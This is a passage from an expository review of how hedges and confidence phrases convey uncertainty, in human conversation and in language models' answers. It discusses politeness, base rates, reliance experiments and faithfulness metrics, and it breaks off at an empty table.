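Elise Kärkkäinen's 2003 book on American conversation treats "I think" as the typical marker of epistemic stance. She argues that speakers show their commitment to a claim as part of an exchange with someone, and that what "I think" does depends on where it falls in that exchange. In her account, "I think" has partly become a discourse marker, an expression like "well" or "you know" that helps organise talk.

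Janet Holmes, who studied New Zealand speech, distinguished a tentative "I think" from a deliberative one. The tentative form often comes at the end of a sentence ("It's on Tuesday, I think") or is said with a tone that falls and then rises. The deliberative form usually opens the sentence and adds weight, as when a committee chair says "I think we should start." A program that counts every "I think" as a hedge wrongly treats the deliberative form as a sign of doubt.

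Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained many hedges as politeness. In their theory, everyone has "face", a wish to be approved of and not imposed on, and criticising or contradicting people threatens it. Speakers soften such acts more when the listener is more powerful or socially distant, or when the act is more serious. Ulmer and colleagues add, from later research, that people hedge more when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. Hedging can therefore be heaviest when someone tells a superior something unwelcome.

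### One sentence in four places

Suppose some colleagues are arranging a meeting, and one of them says "I think it's on Tuesday." The readings below apply these analyses to this example, and tone of voice could change any of them.

If someone has asked when the meeting is, the phrase means roughly what it is taken to mean in surveys of phrase values, which is that Tuesday is likely and the other person may want to check. The speaker has also given a usable answer, unlike "I don't know", and limited the blame they would get if the other person comes on the wrong day.

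Now suppose a colleague has said that the meeting is on Wednesday, so there is still time to finish the slides. If the speaker replies with the same sentence, it contradicts her. The speaker may be in doubt, or may be completely sure, with the invitation open on a screen, and say "I think" only to let her back down gracefully. She can't tell which from the words, though she has more reason to suspect politeness if she is the speaker's manager.

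In the third case, the speaker has already said "It's on Tuesday" and the colleague asks "Are you sure?" The speaker could have said yes, so replying "I think it's on Tuesday" weakens the earlier claim and leaves the colleague to check. "I think" sounded firmer in the reply to the user who thought Sydney was the capital because that reply disagreed with the user's answer. Here the colleague hasn't proposed another day.

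The last listener is the person who set the date. The speaker can hardly be informing her, so she will probably hear a request for confirmation. But if she has just told everyone to come on Monday, she will hear a correction, and the speaker is probably fairly sure. Her status is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what she has just said. This supports Lindwall and colleagues' emphasis on the preceding turn.

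Neither a survey value for "I think" nor a rating of the sentence by itself would reflect these differences.

### Why a plain statement can claim more than "certainly"

Someone who sees rain through a window would say "It's raining," while someone who has only seen wet umbrellas would say "It must be raining." The linguist Lauri Karttunen discussed a puzzle about this use of "must" in 1972. In standard logic, saying that something is necessarily true is at least as strong as saying that it is true, yet "must" sounds weaker than a plain statement.

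Semanticists disagree about why "must" sounds weaker than a plain statement. Daniel Lassiter argues that it is weaker, and requires only that the probability exceed a high threshold. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies argue that it is fully strong but signals that the speaker has inferred the claim rather than observed it directly. If the keys are in one of three boxes and two are empty, "they must be in the third" expresses no doubt. "It must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" also sounds contradictory. Lassiter replies with real examples of people who say "must" while admitting that they aren't sure. If von Fintel and Gillies are right, a scale of probabilities can't capture the difference between "must" and a plain statement.

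The linguist Michael Halliday observed that we only say we are certain when we are not. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation may explain why. Listeners assume that people add words for a reason, so "The meeting is certainly on Tuesday" makes them wonder who doubted it. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, also hold that we should assert only what we know. If so, someone who makes a plain statement already claims to know it, and "certainly" adds little.

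The evidence from readers doesn't support a general rule that plain statements are stronger than boosted ones. Participants in Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' experiment relied on both about equally, and Tao and colleagues' raters scored a sentence with "I'm positive" above an unmarked one, although the two sentences stated different facts. "Certainly" is also a good answer to "Are you sure?" The most defensible conclusion is that a plain statement can claim more when nobody has questioned the matter, because it presents the matter as settled. Once someone has questioned it, a booster can answer that doubt directly.

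Grice's reasoning also assumes that the speaker would have hedged if unsure. A chatbot that states nearly everything plainly doesn't meet that assumption, so its plain statements give users little reason to think it knows the answer. Plain statements do carry some information in the models that Liu and Cohan tested, where whether a model hedged was mostly a steadier sign of its internal confidence than which hedge it chose.

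### What stated uncertainty in models lacks

Ulmer and colleagues apply this research on human speakers to language models. People protect themselves against misinformation by judging how reliable the source is and how plausible the content is, an ability psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Chatbot users often can't judge the content, and the usual clues to a speaker's motives don't help either, since a model can sound like a confident deceiver without intending anything.

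Researchers studying how models express uncertainty have mostly avoided conversational language. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed the methods in 53 papers and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% dealt with phrases that fit naturally into the answer. They also tested the effect of social context on six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model answered the same 250 trivia questions in several roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, and a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

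Calibration also varied widely between roles and models. The ECE of the stated numbers reached 0.44. For phrases, the team used Yule's Y, a measure of association that here runs from −1, when a model hedges only right answers and boosts only wrong ones, to 1 for the reverse. In its standard form, it is:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) ÷ (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a is the number of hedged wrong answers, b hedged right answers, c boosted wrong answers and d boosted right answers. In the running example, where "probably" goes with 14 wrong and 26 right answers and "certainly" with 15 wrong and 45 right, Y is 0.12. The six models' values ranged from perfect use to use that was the wrong way round. But Y is 1 if b or c is zero and both a and d are above zero, and −1 if a or d is zero and both b and c are above zero, so a model that rarely hedges can get an extreme score from a handful of answers.

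Since the questions stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain why models expressed more uncertainty to a monarch. The models seem to have reproduced a social habit found in human writing. However, the models were acting out a relationship set by the prompts, so the test can't show how much they adjust to users who never mention their rank.

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that models should imitate some of the ways people communicate uncertainty, a principle they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They want a model to use its phrases consistently across conversations, to adapt to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and to explain why it is unsure. They say they don't want to make models seem more human.

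The first two aims are in tension, because much of what makes human hedging adaptable also makes it inconsistent. One possible solution is to copy the hedges that help listeners judge a claim and leave out the ones that protect the speaker. If a user is wrong about the date of a meeting, a chatbot that says "I think it's on Tuesday" out of politeness suggests that the date is uncertain. "It's on Tuesday, according to the invitation you pasted" is also polite, and it gives the user something to check.

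### Performed hesitancy

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tries to distinguish real expressions of doubt from wording that only sounds doubtful. His "genuine" markers, such as "probably", "might", "judging by the biopsy results" and "we measured", tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood. His "performed" markers include calling a subject "deeply nuanced" without saying what is uncertain, and saying "it depends on how one defines causation" without defining it.

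He compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human essays all date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models wrote on topics taken from the experts' essays, with instructions to take a clear position and to engage honestly with uncertainty. A language model then labelled every sentence. The fourth row of this table divides the first row by the second, and the other rows give the paper's averages:

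| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio, as the paper defines it | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The models used performed markers twice as often as either experts or non-experts. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

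The paper's two combined measures are less convincing. Its genuine-to-performed ratio is:

genuine markers per sentence ÷ (performed markers per sentence + 1)

Bakhshi takes a value below 1 to mean that performed markers outweigh genuine ones. But the 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero is far larger than any of the performed densities. All three groups therefore score below 1 even though genuine markers outnumber performed ones in each. The formula also ranks the models above the non-experts, while simple division ranks the models last.

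Form-meaning divergence is meant to detect rhetoric that outruns its evidence:

rhetorical devices per sentence × performed markers per sentence ÷ (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The denominator of this fraction hardly differs between the groups. The models use twice as many performed markers as the experts, which is enough to explain their higher score, so the score adds little to the plain count of those markers.

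Even the plain count should be read with caution, because Bakhshi did not systematically check the automatic labels against human coders. He suspects that the instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction could equally have increased it. The labels "genuine" and "performed" describe only the form of the wording. "Probably" counts as genuine even if the model has no basis for it, and "it depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed even if the next sentence gives the definition. The essays contain no dialogue, so they can't show whether a vague hedge would hold up if a user asked the model to explain it.

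For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Martin Porcheron and colleagues placed Amazon Echo speakers in homes for a month, recorded people using them, and used conversation analysis to study how people fitted requests to the device into talk at occasions such as family dinners. They questioned whether such devices should be called "conversational", because taking part in a conversation involves more than producing responses. Chatbots handle follow-up questions far better than those speakers did, but their epistemic status is still unclear. Users may reasonably expect a model to know more than they do about chemistry and less about their own plans. If a user gives the date of their own meeting and the chatbot replies "certainly", the reply can express agreement but can't add independent knowledge of the date.

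### Scoring a phrase in its place

If a phrase's meaning is always specific to the conversation, the phrase seems impossible to score. No two uses of "I think" would belong in the same group, so there would be no accuracy to calculate and no way to compare models. The other three views each have a scoring method, however imperfect, and a theory limited to the claim that context matters can't replace them.

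Defenders of the fourth view can reply that researchers should group answers by more than the phrase. They could score it together with the preceding turn, the relative status of the two parties and the action the speaker is performing. Suppose a model writes "I think" in 100 answers:

| Where "I think" occurs | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer to a question | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
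| Correcting the user | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |

If "I think" counts as 0.70 everywhere, all the answers fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.72, and the ECE is only 0.02. But if readers hear 0.70 in both first answers and corrections, they trust the first answers too much and the corrections too little, so scoring the two separately gives an ECE of 0.14. If readers instead hear 0.60 in first answers and 0.90 in corrections, the separate ECE is zero. The ordinary ECE is 0.02 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

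Researchers could collect the readers' values by showing people the same answer after different preceding turns. They could often infer status from what the user has written, such as "I set the date." The action is harder to label, since even specialists disagree about whether Shelley was asking a question. The user's next message is some evidence. "Oh, thanks" suggests the user accepted the answer as information, and "So it isn't Wednesday?" suggests they took it as a correction. But many users leave without replying, and Heritage warns that the next turn doesn't always settle what the previous speaker was doing.

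The number of groups would also grow quickly. Twenty phrases, four kinds of preceding turn and three levels of relative status make 240 combinations, before any division by action. Checking 50 answers for each would require 12,000 answers, and by Liu and colleagues' estimate each group's accuracy would still be uncertain by about 10%. Researchers could merge any combinations that readers hear alike. If the preceding turn and the parties' status change readers' estimates by only a few points, most combinations would merge and the survey values would be good enough, but shifts of 20 or 30 points would justify the extra work.

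## How much does context change what a phrase conveys?

In the human experiments that report figures, changing the context shifted the average response by about 2 to 10 percentage points. This shift is small compared with the gap between "certainly" and "perhaps", but larger than the gap between "likely" and "probable", which had the same median in both surveys of readers.

### How common the event is

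"You'll probably catch a cold this winter" may sound surer than "You'll probably catch malaria this winter", because most readers know that colds are more common. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested whether knowing an event's base rate (how often events of its kind happen) changes how readers interpret words like "probably".

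In one experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted phrases in medical situations. In a second, students read matched scenarios that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand (its base rate), as judged by a separate group. Interpretations of neutral phrases such as "possible" and high ones such as "usually" rose strongly with the base rate, while those of low phrases such as "rarely" changed much less.

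The students' estimates looked like some kind of average of the phrase's meaning and the base rate. In its simplest form, that would be:

reading = w × phrase value + (1 − w) × base rate

Suppose readers interpret a phrase as a weighted average of its own value and the event's base rate, with weight w on the phrase. If "likely" has a value of 75% and w is 0.8, readers take it as 62% for an event with a 10% base rate and 76% for one with an 80% base rate, a difference of 14 points. If w is 0.5, the difference is 35 points. The same w can't hold for every phrase, because "rarely" shifts less with the base rate than "likely" does. Readers must give the base rate less weight when the phrase expresses a low probability.

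Such averaging can mistakenly count the base rate twice, because a forecaster who says "likely" has presumably already considered how common the event is. But if "likely" covers anything from 60% to 85%, the base rate can help the reader guess where in that range the forecaster's estimate lies. Defenders of a shared scale could accept this kind of context effect, because the reading stays within the phrase's usual range. A reading of 62% is within that range, but the 42.5% that a w of 0.5 gives for the rarer event falls below it.

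Context can also change how people react to numbers. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and had them rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events seemed. The ratings changed with the context. Part of the effect of context may therefore not come from the vagueness of words, and replacing "likely" with "70%" wouldn't remove that part.

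### Bad news

The seriousness of an event affects how people read a probability phrase, even when base rates are equal. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness, which was about as common there. For each condition, participants rated how well ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The percentage a participant rated highest is the peak of that person's reading.

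Among the 810 people in the final sample, the average peak was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Earlier researchers had explained this bias by worry, which might draw people's attention to higher probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected politeness. A doctor who is sure of bad news may still say "possibly" to soften it, and a patient who expects this will hear a high probability. They therefore also asked whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of doubt or out of tact:

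| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia, people | Insomnia, average peak | Deafness, people | Deafness, average peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As doubt | 669 | 57% | 324 | 55% |
| As tact | 141 | 71% | 486 | 74% |
| All participants | 810 | 59% | 810 | 67% |

The peaks for insomnia and deafness are close within each of the first two rows. The overall difference arises mostly because many more people interpreted the phrase as tact when the news was deafness. The 295 people who interpreted it as doubt both times showed almost no bias, with peaks of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. This is good evidence against worry as the main cause, since these people also had to imagine going deaf.

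The average shift of eight points combines very different reactions. The counts imply that 374 people took the phrase as a sign of doubt when it was about insomnia but as tact when it was about deafness, while 29 did the reverse. If only these people's readings moved, and all moved equally far, each would have shifted by about 19 points.

Participants judged whether the doctor was expressing doubt or being tactful after giving their ratings, so some may have chosen tact to justify a high rating. Telling some participants beforehand that the doctor is always blunt would be a stronger test. The researchers also left out 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news. The politeness explanation predicts the opposite bias for this group, so their answers would have been a useful check.

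Disagreement between people was much larger than the effect of severity. The standard deviation of the peaks was about 33 points for each condition, so severity accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in individual readings. A survey value for "possibly" is a poor guide to what one patient will understand, and most of the error would remain even if the survey specified the illness.

How far the result applies to chatbots depends on whether users expect tact from them. A user who thinks a chatbot has been trained to break bad news gently may interpret "this is possibly cancer" the way the deafness group interpreted the doctor's statement, while a user who thinks of it as a calculator may take "possibly" to express only uncertainty.

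### The speaker's other phrases

Listeners also quickly adjust the probabilities they attach to an individual speaker's confidence phrases. Sebastian Schuster and Judith Degen (2020) found this with phrases such as "might" and "probably", according to the summary in *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024).

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used a trivia game to look for a similar effect with AI agents. Participants saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. The points didn't affect their pay. The researchers measured how often people relied on the agent, which is related to perceived confidence but isn't a probability.

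In the experiment on speakers, 50 people played with two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 answers. For the other ten, the confident agent used boosters and the unconfident agent used weak hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% of the time when they came from the unconfident one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, which is the same difference.)

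Participants rated the unconfident agent as less competent than the other agent (2.45 out of 5 against 3.35), and fewer would have chosen to play with it again (40% against 74%). They still relied more on its moderate phrases than on the other agent's. They may have judged each phrase against the agent's other phrases, so that "I'm pretty sure" sounded stronger from an agent that otherwise said "it could be" than from one that otherwise said "undoubtedly".

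Calibration scores based on a fixed scale don't account for context. Two agents could both be right in 55% of their "I'm pretty sure" answers and get the same score for the phrase, even though people would rely on one more than the other.

The five-point difference is less certain than the paper's t-value of about 62 suggests. The team seems to have calculated that value from 1,000 random resamples of the data for each agent, and drawing more resamples can make it arbitrarily large. Working backwards from the t-value gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be between 0 and 10 points. Comparing each participant's own answers for the two agents might narrow that range.

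Some individual phrases showed larger differences, up to 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Those figures rest on far fewer answers, and the largest of many noisy differences will usually overstate the true effect. Reliance also rose most with the unconfident agent for the phrases people had relied on least with the confident one. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a phrase whose figure was low by chance with the confident agent will tend to have a higher figure with the unconfident one.

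### Greetings and subjects

Two further experiments kept the phrases the same but changed the context. In one, an agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greeting made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7 points on average. The paper's abstract reports 30% more reliance on agents that seem more competent, but that figure comes from grouping participants by how their impressions of the agent had changed, so it doesn't measure the effect of the greeting.

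The other experiment varied the subject of the questions. The table shows how often people relied on each kind of phrase, in per cent:

| Subject | Boosters | Moderate phrases | Weak hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1 | 58.5 | 14.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0 | 59.8 | 12.0 |
| Philosophy | 89.1 | 52.7 | 6.2 |
| World religion | 83.9 | 51.0 | 6.8 |
| Law | 83.3 | 49.6 | 7.3 |

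Across these 15 averages, the strength of the phrase accounts for about 99% of the variation and the subject for about 1%. This is the best evidence in these experiments for at least a coarse shared scale. No change of subject made people treat a moderate phrase like a booster or a weak hedge.

The 99% would be much lower if the phrases were closer together in strength. Boosters and weak hedges are near opposite ends of the scale, so the choice between them naturally matters more than the subject. Among the moderate phrases alone, the subject moved reliance by up to ten points. The averages also don't show disagreement between people. People may have relied more on the agent for algebra because they expect computers to be good at it, even if "I think" meant the same to them there as in other subjects.

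### Phrases in a model's input

Confidence phrases also affect language models when they appear in a prompt. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues added each of their fifty phrases to factual questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had the model finish the sentence. If models treated the phrases as people do, "I'm certain" should precede correct answers more often than "maybe" does.

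GPT-3, a 2020 model, was more accurate after hedges than after boosters, at 47% against 40% averaged over four sets of questions. On one set it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Factive phrases such as "We realize it's" accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. In GPT-4 the gap between hedges and boosters was only about three points (82% against 79%), so the effect may be weaker still in current systems.

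They attribute this to the text that models learn from. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers (436 per million) than in questions (222). In the samples of posts that the team read, people asking for help often admitted that they couldn't find the problem, using phrases such as "I'm sure it's a simple error". People giving help often used "I think" to correct someone politely, as in "I think you meant to write…"

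"I'm sure" in these posts is therefore often a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer. This fits the fourth view, that a phrase's force depends on what the speaker is using it to do. The pattern could also plausibly explain GPT-3's results, since a model that learned it might associate "I'm sure" with people who need help. But the counts show only a correlation, and the team didn't test the explanation by training a model on different text.

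Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, put phrases into complete statements. For a question about where a politician died, they wrote one statement for each possible place and had the model calculate the probability of each statement's text. They rescaled these values to add up to 1, then took the statement with the highest value as the model's answer and that value as its confidence. They repeated this with "possibly" or "certainly" in every statement, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan."

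The added word gives no clue about which place is right, so a model that handled it well would choose the same answers as before. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points with "possibly" and 1.4 points with "certainly". Adding "I'm 25% confident that" lowered it by 5.4 points on average and by 15 points in the worst case. "Possibly" lowered accuracy more than "certainly" did, the reverse of the GPT-3 result. The two methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither result supports the idea that models treat these phrases simply as higher or lower probabilities.

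The effects on calibration were mixed. "Possibly" tended to reduce the models' overconfidence, as its meaning would suggest. But in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, "certainly" reduced overconfidence too. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) examined which phrases models choose for themselves. It used controlled stories and frameworks that linguists developed to classify expressions of certainty and evidence. Because researchers can decide what evidence a story contains, they can judge whether a phrase fits that evidence without relying on what the model already knows. The models' ability to produce suitable phrases was limited and not robust. A model that chooses phrases unreliably even when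 it is given the evidence is unlikely to adjust them well to a listener.

### What the user has just said

A user's previous message can change the model's answer as well as how the user reads that answer. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave open models false claims worded in 19 ways, such as "The capital of France might be London" and "The capital of France is definitely London." After each claim, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true one. The analysis covered 16 models and used only facts that each model got right when no claim came first.

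Claims with "might" persuaded the models significantly less than the average wording did, which is roughly how a human listener might respond. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were significantly more persuasive than average, but claims with "definitely" were not. Larger models and instruction-tuned models tended to be persuaded less often, with some exceptions.

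These results matter for the second view, that a phrase means what the model's record shows. Suppose a model's "I think" answers are right 80% of the time after neutral questions, but the model often gives way when a user states something false. Its "I think" answers will be right less often after such messages, so a single accuracy figure pooled across both situations would be wrong for each. The phrase's accuracy also differs between datasets, as described earlier. Du and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers, so they didn't measure this effect on phrases directly.

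In their experiment, the user makes a claim before the model answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed participants one reply per question and recommended studying longer exchanges in future work. Neither experiment tests the most important case for the fourth view, in which a user objects to an answer and the model replies "I think it's Canberra" or "It's certainly Canberra".

### An experiment that could settle the question

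These studies each changed one or two things at a time and used different phrases and measures, so we can't add up their results. A single experiment could vary the phrase, the preceding message and the speaker together. For example, it could test eight phrases, including some with similar meanings, such as "likely" and "probably". Each would follow four kinds of user message: a neutral question, "Are you sure?", a mistaken claim, and a mistaken claim from someone who ought to know. With three speakers (one who hedges often, one who rarely hedges and one with no history), there would be 96 combinations.

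Each participant would first see a series of answers from one speaker, to learn that speaker's habits, then estimate the chance that each of 32 new answers was right. Because people disagree so much, each combination would need about 170 ratings to estimate its average to within five points, assuming a standard deviation of 33 points, as in the study of "possibly". The total would be roughly 16,000 ratings, or 32 from each of about 500 people, which is feasible for an online study.

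The researchers could then work out how much of the variation in readings comes from the phrase, the turn, the speaker, differences between readers, and combinations of these. The combinations matter most for choosing between the views. The table shows two possible results for "Are you sure?", in per cent:

| Phrase | After a neutral question | After "Are you sure?", equal shift | After "Are you sure?", unequal shift |
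|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" | 90 | 80 | 92 |
| "I think" | 65 | 55 | 45 |

If readers' estimates for every phrase fall by ten points after such a challenge, researchers can keep a shared scale and subtract ten. If the estimate for "I think" falls by 20 points while the estimate for "certainly" rises slightly, no single correction will work, and each phrase needs its own value for each kind of turn, as the fourth view predicts. If the speaker's habits also change the estimates by different amounts for different phrases, each model needs its own scale.

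The experiment should also include "I'm 70% sure" as a ninth expression. If context shifts how people interpret the number as much as how they interpret "probably", it is changing how likely they think the answer is, whatever the wording. Only a larger shift for "probably" would show that context changes what the word itself conveys.

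## Do the phrases follow the model's internal confidence?

When a model writes "probably", the word may reflect the model's internal confidence, or the model may be copying how people write about that kind of question. Nobody could tell which from a single answer, but over many answers, phrases that reflect internal confidence should get weaker as that confidence falls.

### A score for faithfulness

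Yona and colleagues give each claim in an answer two numbers. The first is decisiveness, their name for perceived confidence, and the second is sampling agreement over 20 further answers. For an answer with one claim, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", and readers take this as a decisiveness of 0.60. If 15 of the 20 further answers don't contradict it, internal confidence is 0.75 and faithfulness is 0.85. The plain statement "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness would be 0.75.

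A simple average of these scores flatters a model that never hedges if most of the questions are easy for it. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence, average the scores within each group, and then average the groups with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). This example has 100 answers and, for brevity, five groups:

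| Internal confidence | Answers | Faithfulness, plain statements only | Faithfulness, "maybe" on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average over answers | | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Average over groups (cMFG) | | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline cMFG for a model whose wording does not depend on its confidence, which is correct for a model that never hedges. But the wording of a model that puts "maybe" on every answer does not depend on its confidence either, and if readers take "maybe" as 0.5, that model scores 0.76 here and 0.75 with ten groups. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, not that it hedges on the answers it is less confident in.

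In 2024, the team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none expressed any uncertainty, and all scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Yet their answers to the same question often conflicted. On the obscure facts in PopQA, the highest average internal confidence was only about 0.8.

An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also included examples. On the other set of questions, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt. Decisiveness stayed weakly correlated with internal confidence because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others plainly when their repeated answers conflicted.

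Those models are now obsolete, but the range of scores has hardly changed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models, which is still below what a model would score by saying "maybe" with every answer.

### Metacognitive prompts

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science exams and common sense as well as factual questions. With no instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Their wording was often almost fully decisive even when their internal confidence was very low. The researchers also tried four instructions to express uncertainty, which worked about equally well. With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

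Some of the low scores look like measurement errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, which tests how well models spot false claims. A zero would require wording and internal confidence to be at opposite ends of the scale on every answer. Without HaluEval, Gemini's average rises from 0.41 to 0.46 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.45 to 0.50.

A language model scored how decisive each answer was, and its scores correlated at about 0.67 with human ratings of the hedges in short answers. The scoring method from the 2024 study reached only 0.21 on the same test, so the 2024 scores may be less reliable than they seemed. The new judge's instructions are not entirely consistent, though. They rank "likely" above "probable", but their scored examples give 0.27 to a sentence with "likely" and 0.69 to one with "probably".

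The main proposal in *MetaFaith* is a set of prompts based on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which told a model that it was good at sensing its own confidence. The most effective version also listed sample hedges with probabilities from the 2019 survey of readers. Averaged over the datasets, these prompts raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction to hedge. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the simple instruction.

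Much of this gain came from the sample hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, 0.68 to 0.69 with prompts that included the hedges but didn't mention metacognition, and 0.75 with prompts that did both. Across the four models in this test, the hedges alone produced between half and about three-quarters of the improvement. A model given a list of graded phrases can score better without becoming more aware of its own confidence.

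GPT-4o mini scored 0.75, but a model that put "maybe" on every answer would get the same score, so this result can't show that its wording followed its confidence. Liu and Cohan found narrower differences between phrases with a similar prompt, as we would expect if models hedged more but not more selectively. Reporting the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence under these prompts would help determine whether the wording follows confidence.

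Liu and colleagues also had people compare answers written under the metacognitive prompts with answers written under the simple instruction. People preferred the metacognitive answers in 83% of the comparisons, and the judges agreed closely with one another. This is good evidence that people prefer such answers, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a person can't judge whether a hedge matches a model's sampling agreement without seeing the model's other attempts at the question.

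### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. It could plausibly weaken the link between wording and internal confidence, since it rewards answers that people like. Two studies from August 2026 offer only indirect evidence on this, because both asked models for numerical confidence rather than phrases.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, relative to the other options.

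The team averaged stated confidence and internal confidence separately for each combination of task, model and prompt. Across these averages, the two had a weak positive correlation in base models (0.26) and essentially none in instruction-tuned models (−0.005, p = 0.96). This suggests that instruction tuning may break the link between them.

The results for individual questions don't support that reading. When the team calculated the correlation across questions within each setting, it averaged 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). These within-setting correlations matter to users, who need to know which answers to doubt. A correlation between averages shows only whether a model reports more confidence in settings where its internal confidence is higher overall.

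For two further tasks that required free-form answers, the team estimated internal uncertainty from how much five sampled answers varied in meaning. On TriviaQA, stated confidence followed this measure more closely in the instruction-tuned version for nine of the ten model pairs listed. For one Mistral model, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.55.

The correlation between averages may be near zero because internal confidence varies too little. In many instruction-tuned models, the probability of the chosen option is close to 1 on almost every question. Suppose a model's stated confidence equals its internal confidence plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If internal confidence also has a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the two is 0.71. If internal confidence has a standard deviation of only 0.02, the correlation falls to 0.10, even though stated confidence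 depends on internal confidence in the same way.

*MetaFaith* contains a similar conflict between measures over whether instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more or less faithful. Across the paper's settings, average decisiveness and average internal confidence had a correlation of 0.65 for the base version and −0.09 for the instruction-tuned version. But with no instruction to hedge, the instruction-tuned version had the higher cMFG, at 0.52 against 0.47.

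The second study, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons. It also lowered entropy in all nine, which means that the models concentrated their probability on fewer options. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, with accuracy and stated confidence in per cent and entropy on a scale from 0 to 1:

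| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
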